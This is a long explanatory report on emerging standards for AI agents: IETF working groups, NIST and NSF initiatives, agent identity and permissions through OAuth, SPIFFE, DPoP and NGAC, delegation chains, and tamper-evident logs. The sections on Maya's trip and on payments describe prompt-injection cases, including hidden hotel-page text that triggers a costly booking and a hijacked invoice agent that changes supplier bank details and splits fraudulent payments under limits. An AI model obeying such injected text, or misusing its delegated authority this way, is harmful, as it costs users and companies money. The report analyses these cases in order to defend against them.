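**Finding an agent.** On 22 October 2026 the IETF approved a working group that could partly make up for A2A's lack of a registry. Under its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), a patient's assistant that knows the dental practice's web name could look up which agents the practice has, how to reach them and which protocols they use. It could not search for the best dentist in town, because the charter excludes ranking and open-ended search. The charter also excludes managing agents' identities and most methods of deciding whom to trust, so the assistant would still need another way to judge an unfamiliar practice.

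The charter's history shows how consensus works. On 31 August one IETF director, Roman Danyliw, blocked an earlier version that limited discovery to cases within a local network, within an organisation or between organisations. He asked what that ruled out. The version approved seven weeks later gives an example of each case and limits the last to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. The objection delayed the charter but made it clearer, and the group still has to write its protocol.

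**Coordinating several agents.** A more ambitious proposal was to add a shared layer beneath MCP and A2A to manage long tasks that pass through many agents. Suppose an assistant is arranging a business trip through several companies' agents and the user says, "Cancel the hotel, keep the flight." The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps through two others, without stopping the rest of the work.

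Interest was strong from the start. A participant's account in IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes an informal meeting in Montreal with 125 people in the room and about as many online. A March 2026 session in Shenzhen was meant to survey related efforts elsewhere, including the Linux Foundation's, according to Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). In July, 368 people attended the IETF session in Vienna where supporters asked for a working group.

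Participants in Vienna favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent. One participant pointed out that MCP was about to remove its own sessions. Another asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already manage context on a large scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. Stephen Farrell doubted that agents could safely pass complicated authorization information to one another, since nobody had built a working example, and suggested waiting for one.

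These are serious objections, and another show of hands adds to them. Although 137 people were willing to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. A specification that few people implement would do little for interoperability. The charter approved in October lists this group, AGENTPROTO, among the groups the discovery group should coordinate with, so the IETF had probably formed it by then or expected to.

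In November the IETF scheduled a session in San Francisco on whether to start a group on auditing. The agenda included the difference between keeping a log and auditing one, and the privacy problems involved.

### Web, identity and security groups

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. It does most of its work on agents in community groups, which anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. One of them, the AI Agent Protocol group, spent most of its last meeting of 2025 on authentication and on identities that work across platforms (Chang, 2025). Another, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, has a draft charter for work on shared meanings, so that two agents would interpret terms such as "delegation" and "intent" the same way.

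The OpenID Foundation and the FIDO Alliance already have standards in wide use. OpenID Connect lets people log in to one service with an account from another, and FIDO's passkeys replace passwords with a credential on the user's phone or computer. Both were designed for people. A passkey could help confirm that a customer approved an agent's purchase, but it wouldn't by itself identify the agent. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper on identity management for agents analyses the problem but is not a specification.

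The steering committee of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, approved version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March. The document recommends giving each agent its own identity and extending companies' existing login systems. It uses "MUST" in capitals, as technical standards do, but it is guidance that no company has to follow. For a business that has to deploy an agent this year, it is more useful than a charter for a future protocol.

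### What NIST and the National Science Foundation offer

Under the initiative's first pillar, NIST offers technical meetings and "gap analyses", which compare what developers need with what existing standards cover. NIST would turn the results into voluntary guidelines for standards committees to build on. It also promises to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies to bring more people into international standards work.

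Under the second pillar, NIST looks for obstacles to interoperable protocols, while NSF provides funding through its Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme. This funding could matter a great deal, because companies have good reasons to pay for new features their customers want, but fewer reasons to pay someone to review other people's code or answer security reports for ten years. NIST says the programme covers agent protocols, but names no grant, amount or recipient. The programme could plausibly help, but its existence doesn't yet show that any agent protocol has become safer.

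NIST has also been working with the organisations that will use agents. At a conference in Washington on 6 May 2026, Stevie Bergman of CAISI described a project to reduce barriers to agents in healthcare, financial services and education. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), Bergman said NIST could support experts in these fields through pilots and evaluations, then publish papers and guidelines based on what it learned.

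This could fill a gap in the private system. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the same audience that it had been hard to involve a wide range of professions in standards work because the discussions became too technical. A hospital probably won't send a nurse to a week of IETF meetings, but it might send one to a NIST session on agents in hospitals.

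NIST's ability to build and test things may be even more useful. The NCCoE could build the working example that Farrell wanted to see. If it used agents from three competing developers and published the faults it found, the IETF could base its discussions on evidence instead of diagrams.

NIST can't do this quickly for every protocol, though. Jesse Dunietz, who leads its work on AI standards policy, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older systems that make predictions. Companies still use those systems widely, so the people who understand AI testing can't drop them to work on agents.

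### Is the initiative an answer to China?

In its launch notice, NIST gave "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of its aims but didn't mention China. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, connects that aim to China. It describes a month in which Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI all launched models for agents, and warns that Chinese organisations often dominate international technical bodies. It argues that NIST's standards would help the US shape how agents develop around the world.

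The brief gives no figures for Chinese dominance, and the evidence from work on agents is more mixed. In Vienna, five of the eight people who presented the proposal for coordinating agents worked for Huawei, Alibaba or China Mobile, two for Cisco and one for Nokia, according to the draft IETF minutes. But presenting the proposal didn't give them control of it, since attendees rejected its scope. The two protocols it was meant to support also came from American companies.

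Engineers from Chinese and American companies also write standards together. Staff of China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco all helped to write *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, a draft from July (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026). FDD itself notes that Alibaba designed its latest products to work with agents made in the West. A company that wants foreign customers has a strong commercial reason to do this.

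Governments have also taken different approaches to agents at home:

- **China** set a target in August 2025 for agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. This is a goal for use, not a technical standard, but it gives Chinese companies a reason to agree on how their agents connect.
- **The EU** has not made agents a separate subject in its main request for AI standards, which covers matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An agent that sorts job applications could still fall under those standards, because the AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.
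- **Singapore** published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026, a month before NIST launched its initiative. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, make particular people accountable for it and decide which actions need human approval.

Singapore's framework is closer to NIST's approach than to the EU's, and it shows that a small country can publish practical advice without leading in the technology. A protocol differs from such advice because its value depends on how many others use it.

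### Would American leadership help?

One country's leadership can speed the adoption of a standard if other countries trust the result. In 1997 NIST opened a public competition for a new encryption standard and set the tests for entries. Cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates, and in 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is now used all over the world.

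NIST has also lost trust before over a standard that appeared to serve a national interest. It had approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped to develop. In 2013, leaked documents led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had given itself a way to predict the generator's output. NIST withdrew its approval the following year, but the affair damaged confidence in its other work. A foreign company that reads about "dominance" in the launch notice may reasonably wonder whose interests a NIST proposal on agent identity would serve.

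The practical danger is that countries settle on different protocols. If there were an American protocol and a Chinese one, and every company wanted to sell everywhere, the 10 agent products and 20 tools in the earlier example would need up to 60 implementations instead of about 30. Huawei and Tencent have chosen A2A, so this split has not started yet, but treating agent standards as a national contest could make it more likely.

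Large companies may gain an advantage even if no government favours them. In the year to November 2026, the IETF met in Montreal, Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco. People can take part online, but following several groups for a year still takes a lot of an engineer's time, which Cisco and Huawei can spare more easily than a start-up with six employees.

The finished standard can also favour large companies. If websites admitted only agents with credentials from a few big providers, every small developer would depend on those providers. In the Web Bot Auth charter, the IETF tells the group to avoid such bottlenecks and consider the effects on the openness of the web. NIST could help by publishing free tests that small developers can run without joining a committee. NSF could pay independent engineers to maintain protocols that large companies would otherwise control.

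## How can an agent get its own identity and limited permissions?

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how companies could use existing standards to give agents their own identities and permissions, so that agents don't have to log in as employees. The NCCoE published their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on 5 February.

### What the concept paper proposes

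Four NIST employees, Harold Booth, Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Joshua Roberts, wrote the paper. They propose a project in which the NCCoE would build an example system from products already on sale and publish a guide to building one like it. They describe the project as planned in one passage and as only under consideration in another. In November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

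The paper names five areas of interest:

- **Identification:** telling agents apart from people.
- **Authorization:** granting agents rights and enforcing the limits.
- **Delegation:** linking an agent to the user it acts for.
- **Logging:** linking each action to the agent that took it.
- **Data flows:** recording where an agent's prompts and other input came from, so that a company can consider their origin before the agent acts.

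Tracking data flows is the least conventional of these. Access control normally depends on who is making a request, but a hijacked agent is dangerous because of what it has just read.

The example system has three proposed settings, all inside an organisation. Agents could help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars, analyse security data and respond to threats, or develop and deploy software. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) asked NIST, on behalf of the password company 1Password, to treat developing and deploying software as separate cases. This makes sense because a reviewer can reject bad code before anyone uses it, but an agent that installs code on live systems can affect customers at once.

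The questions to the public fall into six groups: identification, authentication, authorization, auditing, prompt injection, and general matters such as current uses. They include whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how a company can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. In Anthropic's example of the second problem, an agent works out salaries from documents it is allowed to read.

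Like CAISI, Booth and colleagues leave out document search and models that only produce text. They also leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, because an organisation has more control over agents it runs itself. This is a sensible place to start, but it excludes cases such as a dental practice whose booking system has to deal with a stranger's agent. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that websites check short-lived signed credentials on every request and give unknown agents limited permissions, such as read-only access. A stranger's agent could then look up the practice's available appointments but not book one.

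### Booking a trip with an identity of its own

Suppose an employee called Maya asks an office agent to book her a trip to Denver. The agent has to read her calendar and use the company's travel service. The concept paper lists several standards for identity and permission, as well as MCP, which can carry the agent's requests to the calendar and the travel service.

The agent first needs an account. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard way for one system to create, change or remove accounts in others. The company uses SCIM to create the agent's accounts in the calendar and travel services, and later to remove them so that an attacker can't find a forgotten one. SCIM doesn't check who is logging in or decide what they may do. Removing an account may not cancel credentials the agent already holds, which is one reason to keep them short-lived.

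The agent's program then has to prove what it is. A password stored with the program would do this, but anyone who copied the password could pretend to be the agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids the stored password by having trusted software examine where and how the program is running. SPIRE is software that does this. An administrator first registers the program's identity and the machine that may obtain it, as SecureW2's *Workload Identity* explains. SPIRE checks the machine, for example by querying the cloud provider or reading a security chip. It then checks the program on that machine and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity. (In SPIRE's documentation, SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, "agent" means a component of SPIRE itself.)

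SPIRE checks an AI agent's scaffolding. If the model runs on its developer's servers, SPIRE won't detect when the developer replaces it. For higher-risk agents, the Coalition for Secure AI wants a signed list of the approved code and model, and a check that the running versions match the list.

One program may also run many agents. According to DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, a program's identity can serve as the agent's identity only if each agent has exactly one program, a registry records which agents exist, and the identity survives restarts. If Maya's agent and a colleague's share a program, the company needs another way to tell them apart.

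Next, the company has to know that the request comes from Maya. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, handles this. Maya logs in to the company's login service, which sends the agent's software a signed identity token with her details.

The agent now has an account and a proven identity, and the company knows who is using it, but the agent still has no permission to open Maya's calendar. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* explains that SPIFFE was not designed to show that an agent is acting for Alice, with a limited permission, for thirty minutes.

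OAuth fills most of that gap. Once Maya has approved the access, the company's authorization server issues an access token for the calendar service. In simplified form, it contains:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | Someone else making up a token |
| Subject | Maya | Using the token to open another employee's calendar |
| Audience | The calendar service | Using the token at the travel service |
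| Scope | Read calendar | Changing or deleting appointments |
| Expiry | 10:10, ten minutes after issue | Using a stolen token the next day |

These fields protect Maya only if the calendar service checks them all, along with the issuer's digital signature. Otherwise an attacker could write "Maya" in a token of their own. To book the flight, the agent needs a second token with a different scope and the travel service as its audience.

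This token doesn't identify the agent, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends adding a field that does. The company can then set separate limits for Maya and the agent. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines SPIFFE with OAuth in this way and allows only what both the user's and the agent's permissions cover. The agent can't approve expenses for Maya if only she has permission to approve them. It also can't open the director's calendar on her behalf if she isn't allowed to see it, even if the agent may read every sales calendar.

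### What a thief can do with a stolen credential

Many companies still give agents a permanent API key, a string of characters that a program sends with every request. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by Fisher and Galluzzo, these keys usually give anyone who has them access to a whole service, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Suppose the agent's credential ends up in a log at 10:00 on Monday and an attacker reads the log on Wednesday. A permanent key would still work until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled it. The token in the table would have expired at 10:10 on Monday, and even before then it would only have let the attacker read one calendar.

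A short token lifetime helps less against an attacker who reads the log as the software writes it. At ten requests a second, a program can make 6,000 requests in ten minutes, which is more than enough to copy a calendar. The attacker may also steal a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's software uses to get new access tokens.

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, much like cash. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a way to bind it to its rightful holder:

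1. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a message signed with the private key. The authorization server binds the token to that public key.
3. With each request to the calendar service, the software sends a newly signed message. The signature covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
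4. The calendar service checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token. If anything is wrong, it refuses the request.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. Binding also helps if the agent sends its token to a dishonest service, because that service can't use the token elsewhere. The audience field should already prevent such reuse, but Fett and colleagues say that limiting tokens to one audience has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

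DPoP protects much less against an attacker who can run code inside the agent's software. Such an attacker can use the private key without copying it, and can also sign messages dated in the future to use later. A service can block these prepared messages by requiring each one to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose, but this doesn't block requests the attacker makes through the software itself. DPoP also doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent's own software signs the harmful request.

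### Permissions finer than "book travel"

A scope such as "book travel" covers both a $200 flight and a $20,000 one. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* replaces such labels with a structured description of the requested action. One of its examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Maya's agent could ask to book one return flight to Denver, leaving on Tuesday and returning on Thursday, for at most $600. The authorization server asks Maya to approve those details and attaches them to the token, and the travel service has to refuse anything else.

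Developers have to write these requests carefully. If a single entry lists read and write access for both calendars and expense reports, it covers all four combinations. An agent that only needs to read the calendar and write the expense report should send two separate entries.

A harder problem is that each service defines its own fields, so software has no general way to tell whether one request is for broader permission than another. For example, $200 a night may be more or less than $700 a trip. The agent's software also has to use fields that the service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way to look these up, but it was still a draft in June. Without a standard, programmers have to learn each service's format separately, much as they did with custom connectors before MCP.

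Some decisions also depend on facts that change after Maya gives her approval. Her company may freeze all travel at 10:05, when the agent already holds a valid token. The travel service could ask a separate policy service whether the current rules allow the request. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) standardises that question. It has a subject (who wants access), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time. The answer is true or false, and the policy service can add a reason or ask for a stronger login.

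This API comes from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group. The foundation's members approved it by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The API lets a company change its policy software without rewriting every service that uses that software. The specification doesn't cover the rules themselves, so a policy service that follows it will still return bad decisions if its rules are bad.

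The concept paper lists Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard way to write those rules. NIST led the work on NGAC, as NIST's *Policy Machine and Next Generation Access Control* (2020) explains, so its inclusion is weak evidence that companies want it.

NGAC represents a policy as a graph, a set of points joined by links. NIST's *Comparison of ABAC Standards for Data Services* describes four kinds of relation. Assignments put users and objects into groups. Associations give a group of users certain rights over a group of objects. Prohibitions take rights away and override associations. Obligations change the graph automatically when a specified event happens.

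Suppose the company assigns Maya's agent to a group called "travel assistants", which has the right to read "sales calendars". Maya's calendar is in that group of objects. One of her entries, a meeting about a takeover, also falls under a separate confidentiality policy. NGAC allows an action only if every policy that covers the object grants the right and no prohibition applies. The decisions would be:

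- **Read "team lunch": allow.** Only the calendar policy covers this entry. The agent is a travel assistant, the entry is in the sales calendars, and the association between the two groups includes reading. No prohibition applies.
- **Read "takeover meeting": deny.** The calendar policy grants the right, but the confidentiality policy gives it to no group that contains the agent.
- **Move "team lunch": deny.** The agent has no right to change entries.

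Denying the agent access to the takeover meeting protects a secret, but the agent then can't see that Maya is busy and may book a flight that leaves during the meeting. A better policy would treat the meeting's time and title as separate objects and let the agent read only the time. NGAC can do this because an object can be a single field of a record, but somebody has to divide up the data and maintain the rules.

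### Least privilege when nobody knows the next step

The programmer of an ordinary booking tool knows in advance which systems it will use. If the direct flight has sold out, Maya's agent may try to check trains, read the travel policy or look at a colleague's calendar to move a meeting. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". There are several partial answers but no general one.

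A company could study typical trips and give the agent a fixed set of permissions. This is easy to test and suits routine work, but DePriest and colleagues describe a case where it fails. An agent that deploys software starts with access to test systems and needs access to production systems only after the tests pass. A fixed set that included both would let the agent change the live product before testing is complete, while a set limited to test systems would keep it from finishing the job.

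The agent could instead start with little access and ask for more. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, suggests sending the requests to a person or another authorised agent, with enough detail for the reviewer to understand them out of context. But people tire of frequent requests, and NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. A second agent won't tire, but if it reads text that the first agent copied from a hostile website, the text may mislead both.

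Maya could instead approve a plan at the start, as Anthropic suggested to CAISI. But if the direct flight sells out, the agent needs a new approval. A plan broad enough to avoid this, by also allowing trains, hotels and a change of date, would restrict the agent very little.

DePriest and colleagues want systems to treat every agent as compromised by default and to base its access on a check of the running program, made as close as possible to each action. This works well against a program that someone has replaced or moved to an unapproved machine. It doesn't detect hijacking, because a hijacked agent still runs the approved program on the approved machine.

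The Coalition for Secure AI would base each decision on additional information, including a risk score and the agent's stated purpose. A purpose is weak evidence if the model supplies it, since a hijacked model can label a theft "process invoice". The purpose would be more useful if ordinary software recorded it from Maya's original request, before the agent read any outside content.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already read. An NGAC obligation could stop a running program from writing anywhere outside the confidential area once it has read a confidential file. The coalition similarly suggests marking agents that have handled sensitive data as "tainted" and blocking their access to outside services until someone clears the mark. This is one of the more promising ideas because it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's steps.

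The rule can easily block legitimate work. If Maya's agent reads one confidential appointment, it can no longer contact the airline. The rule can also miss harm that comes from combining harmless facts, as in the salary example, because no single document would trigger it.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes certifying agents' behaviour before giving them sensitive access. Testing is worthwhile, but a certificate reflects only the tests already run, and new attacks can quickly make it outdated.

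For an errand like Maya's, it is probably best to limit the result and leave the steps fairly open. She can't predict which websites the agent will visit, but she knows she wants one trip, on certain dates, for less than a certain sum. A detailed OAuth request can express those limits. The agent could then search freely and would need to ask Maya only if it had to exceed them.

This works poorly for a request such as "find out why sales fell in March". The agent might need almost any file in the company, and the result has no price or date that the company could limit. The company could let the agent read widely in an environment with no outside connections, and have an employee check the report before it leaves that environment. That would prevent most leaks, but the agent couldn't look anything up on the web.

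### When every permission is valid

Suppose Maya also needs a hotel and allows the agent to spend up to $600. One hotel's web page contains hidden text stating that company policy requires booking the hotel's non-refundable rate. The model accepts this and books the room for $580.

SPIRE has confirmed that the approved program is running. The token has the right issuer, subject, audience and scope, and it hasn't expired. The DPoP signature is genuine because the agent's own software made it. The policy service returns "true" because Maya's agent is allowed to book a $580 hotel. Security specialists call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". The spending limit keeps Maya's loss below $600, but none of the checks can detect that she wouldn't have chosen this hotel.

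The loss can be much larger when an agent handles a company's payments. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker uses prompt injection to make it change supplier records and start fraudulent payments. Elsewhere, the coalition gives an example of a stricter rule that lets an invoice agent pay only if it acts for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

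This rule would stop a payment to an unknown company. But if the agent can also edit supplier records, an attacker could have it replace an approved supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the payment might then pass. Ten false invoices for 4,900 each, totaling 49,000, could also pass one by one.

A limit on the daily total would reduce the damage from repeated payments. To protect the bank details, the company could use an NGAC obligation that withdraws an agent's right to pay suppliers as soon as it edits a supplier's record. A different employee or agent would then have to make the payment. These controls would work even if the model didn't detect the attack, but whoever makes the payment would still need to check the new bank details with the supplier.

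## How can an action be traced when agents act for people or call other agents?

A month after Maya's trip, her company asks why it paid $580 for a non-refundable hotel room. Maya says she never chose that rate. To settle the matter, the company needs to know who made the booking, whose permission they used and what they had read beforehand.

### Impersonation and delegation

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from 2020, distinguish two ways for a program to act for somebody. In impersonation, the travel service receives a credential that identifies only Maya. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the credential names them both. The same booking would leave different entries in the service's log:

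| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04 | 10:04 |
| Action | Book hotel, $580 | Book hotel, $580 |
| Done by | Maya | Travel agent |
| On behalf of | (blank) | Maya |

Because the impersonation entry is wrong, Maya may get the blame for the agent's choice, or she could book an expensive room herself and blame the agent. A company can limit impersonation to one service, a few minutes or a single use, but none of these limits corrects the log.

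Some companies let agents log in as staff, even for sensitive work. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' logins to read email and files about possible acquisitions, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. It names no firms and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Sharing logins makes stolen accounts harder to detect, because security software looks for unusual behaviour and assumes that each account has one user.

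### How token exchange names both

Token exchange lets an agent trade the credentials it has for a new token that suits the next service. For delegation, it works like this:

1. The agent's software sends the company's authorization server a token that represents Maya and another that identifies the agent. It also states which service it wants to use and what permission it needs.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. Maya's token can include a field that names a party allowed to do so.
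3. The server issues a new token for the travel service.
4. The agent sends the new token with its booking request. The travel service checks the token and can record both names.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
Subject:     Maya
Actor:       travel agent
Audience:    travel service
Permission:  book one hotel room, at most $600
Expires:     10:10
```

The standard does not require the authorization server to name the agent, so a company can adopt token exchange and still have logs that show only Maya. The exchange also does not create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Maya's token at 10:05, the agent's token may keep working until 10:10 unless the company has built its own way to pass on the cancellation.

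### When a travel agent calls a payments agent

Suppose the travel agent finds a room and asks a payments agent to pay for it. The payments agent exchanges the token it received for one that the company's card service will accept:

```
Subject:     Maya
Actor:       payments agent
               Previous actor: travel agent
Audience:    card service
Permission:  pay this hotel, at most $580
Expires:     10:10
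```

Each further agent adds another layer, so the card service can log the whole chain. But it isn't allowed to consider previous actors when deciding whether to allow the payment, because Jones and colleagues make them "informational only". If the company learns that someone has hijacked the travel agent, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens for that agent's requests, because the card service can't refuse them on that ground.

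Within a single company, tokens can use nested actors to represent a request that passes from a person through several agents. The OpenID Foundation was therefore too pessimistic about this case when it told NIST that existing tokens don't represent such requests cleanly. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) makes the narrower and more convincing complaint that the standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across different types of token. An agent's name could therefore disappear when a server converts one type into another.

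### Why permissions should shrink at each step

Each agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably only what the next task needs. In this example, the spending limit falls at each step:

| Who receives permission | From whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Her company | $2,000 for the trip |
| Travel agent | Maya | $600 for one hotel room |
| Payments agent | Travel agent | $580 to one named hotel |

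If an attacker hijacks the payments agent while it handles this request, the token allows a payment of at most $580, and only to that hotel.

Suppose the payments agent serves the whole company and has its own permission to pay up to $50,000. If the card service checks only that permission, a hijacked travel agent could request a $5,000 payment and get it, although Maya authorized it to spend only $600. The payments agent would be a confused deputy. The log might still name everyone correctly, which would help the company find the fault but not recover the money.

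However, shrinking permissions don't limit total spending. The travel agent could let two payments agents spend up to $600 each. Neither would exceed the travel agent's own limit, but together they could spend $1,200. Some part of the system, probably the card service, has to keep a running total for Maya's hotel.

Whether token exchange reduces permissions depends on the authorization server's rules. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) points out that a service outside the company often can't check those rules from the token alone. Dollar limits are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether "manage the Denver trip" is broader than "change bookings for Maya".

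### Carrying the record from system to system

A request, such as a booking, may pass through a dozen programs inside one company. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that stays with the request. When the request enters the company's network, a gateway exchanges its access token for a transaction token signed by a central service. The transaction token contains a unique transaction number, identifies the user and lists details that must not change. In the draft's example, those details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token lasts six minutes.

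Each program passes the token on unchanged and can check its own instructions against it. If a compromised program changed 100 shares to 10,000, the next program could detect that the order no longer matched the token. A program may request a replacement token with narrower permissions but not wider ones, and the replacement must keep the same transaction number and user.

The transaction number makes it possible to find every log entry for one request. Programs must not log the complete token, because an attacker could steal it from the logs. They can instead log a fingerprint of the token, or its contents without the signature.

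The draft records which program requested the token but has no dedicated field for an AI agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it, but this is still one engineer's proposal. The IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the main draft by late August and planned to submit it for approval in December.

The names in these records are the subject of **Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE)**, an IETF group. It is working on how workloads, meaning software that runs for a particular purpose, identify themselves to one another. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a design that gives each workload an identifier and a credential tied to a cryptographic key. SPIFFE identifiers fit this design.

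How well an action can be traced depends a lot on whether the architecture assigns an identifier to a program in general or to each running copy of it. If a company runs 50 copies of its travel agent under one identifier, investigators can tell from the log that the travel agent booked a room, but not which copy did it. They would need to know which copy it was if an attacker had compromised only one.

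At a WIMSE meeting on AI agents in June, presenters argued that agents are workloads and that engineers should combine existing standards before inventing new ones, according to IETF (2026) minutes. This approach is reasonable for identity, but a workload identifier doesn't record whom an agent is acting for. The WIMSE architecture was still a working group draft in July. Editors hoped to finish a related draft on credentials before the IETF's November meeting.

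The **Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant**, a draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), is meant for connections between companies. Suppose Maya's agent has to file the hotel receipt with an outside expense service that employees sign in to through their company's login service. The agent's software gives the login service proof that Maya has logged in and asks for a grant addressed to the expense service. It then sends the grant to the expense service's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues its own access token.

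Maya doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate page, and her company can decide which connections to allow. But the draft has no rules for processing the agent's own credential, so the grant may identify Maya and the application without identifying the agent. Parecki and colleagues warn that careless rules could let software combine Maya's valid token with an unrelated agent's, making that agent appear to have more authority than it does. The May 2026 version was still a working group draft.

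It builds on a more general method in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), which is closest to completion. By late August, the IETF had approved it, and it was waiting for final editing before publication. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) describes an open-source implementation of both drafts, with tests, and raises one possible issue with each. This suggests that programmers can build the designs as written, but it is weaker evidence that products from different companies will work together or that the designs will withstand attack.

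### What is still missing between organisations

The chaining method requires the two organisations to trust each other already, usually because one has accepted the other's cryptographic keys. That suits a company and its expense service, but it is less useful when Maya's agent contacts a small hotel in Denver for the first time.

Even between partners, part of the record may not be passed on, because the sending company's server can remove or change information before it issues the grant. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a proposal to remove internal details that the partner doesn't need. This protects the company's secrets, but the partner may then be unable to tell which agents handled the request.

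Cancelling a permission is also harder. The hotel could check every request with Maya's company, but this would slow each booking and fail whenever the company's server was down. The company would also learn where and when the agent used its permission. The hotel could instead keep a local list of cancelled permissions. If it updated the list every hour, an agent that lost its permission at 10:05 might be able to book until 11:00.

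Reece concludes that no widely deployed system does three things together: let one organisation check a chain of permissions from another, narrowed as it is passed on, without contacting the issuer; handle cancellation; and produce audit records that the organisations can combine. Reece's document is an individual draft that no working group has adopted, but the status of the other drafts supports this conclusion. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, another individual draft, also finds that no standard defines a portable, unchangeable record of which agent used whose credential, for what purpose and through which chain.

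The OAuth working group expanded its charter in June 2026 to cover agents that act for users, and DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group. With so many drafts, companies could easily adopt incompatible ones.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A correct log entry is of little use if someone can change it later without being noticed. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A common method makes tampering evident rather than preventing it.

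The method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. Each log record includes the fingerprint of the record before it (shortened and invented here):

| Record | Content | Fingerprint of previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 Maya allows up to $600 for a hotel | None |
| 2 | 10:04 Travel agent books a room for $580 | 7c1e |
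| 3 | 10:05 Payments agent pays the hotel $580 | b94a |

If someone changes $580 to $480 in record 2, the record's fingerprint is no longer b94a, so it doesn't match the one stored in record 3. The person would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change.

An administrator who controls the whole log could rewrite it or delete the last few records. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. A rewritten log would not match that outside copy. Neither the fingerprints nor the outside copy helps if the software recorded something false or recorded nothing.

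### What a signature proves

Booth and colleagues also ask about non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action can't plausibly deny it later. Digital signatures provide this because only the signer has the private key, whereas either party could have used a shared password.

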